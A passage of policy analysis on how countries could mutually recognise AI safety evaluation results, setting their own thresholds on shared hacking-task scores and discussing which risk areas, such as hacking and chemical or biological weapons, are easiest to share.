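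Countries can share measurements and set their own limits, as they do with pesticides. Suppose a model can complete 30% of a set of hacking tasks. A country whose hospitals use old, badly protected computers might restrict any model that scores above 20%, while one with better defences might set the limit at 50%. Both can use the same result. Scale compared its evaluations to college readiness tests. Similarly, universities can accept the same test score and set different entry requirements.

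Accepting another country's test results works well when a program can check whether the model found the right flag, but less well when the scorer has to decide whether an answer was harmful, because that decision may reflect one country's law or values. The Canadian annotator who objected to the copyright prompt about *The Waste Land* was applying Canadian law correctly. Institutes could share the model's answers and let each country score them again, but then each country would need its own judges, and mutual recognition would save only the cost of running the model.

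Accepting each other's results also requires countries to want the same risks tested. The European and American lists both include hacking and biological and chemical weapons, so an agreement could begin with those. Hacking would be the easier one to start with, because many of the tasks are already public, while the weapons tests are among the hardest to share safely. For harmful manipulation, the EU would probably have to develop and pay for the tests itself, or find other countries that share its concern.
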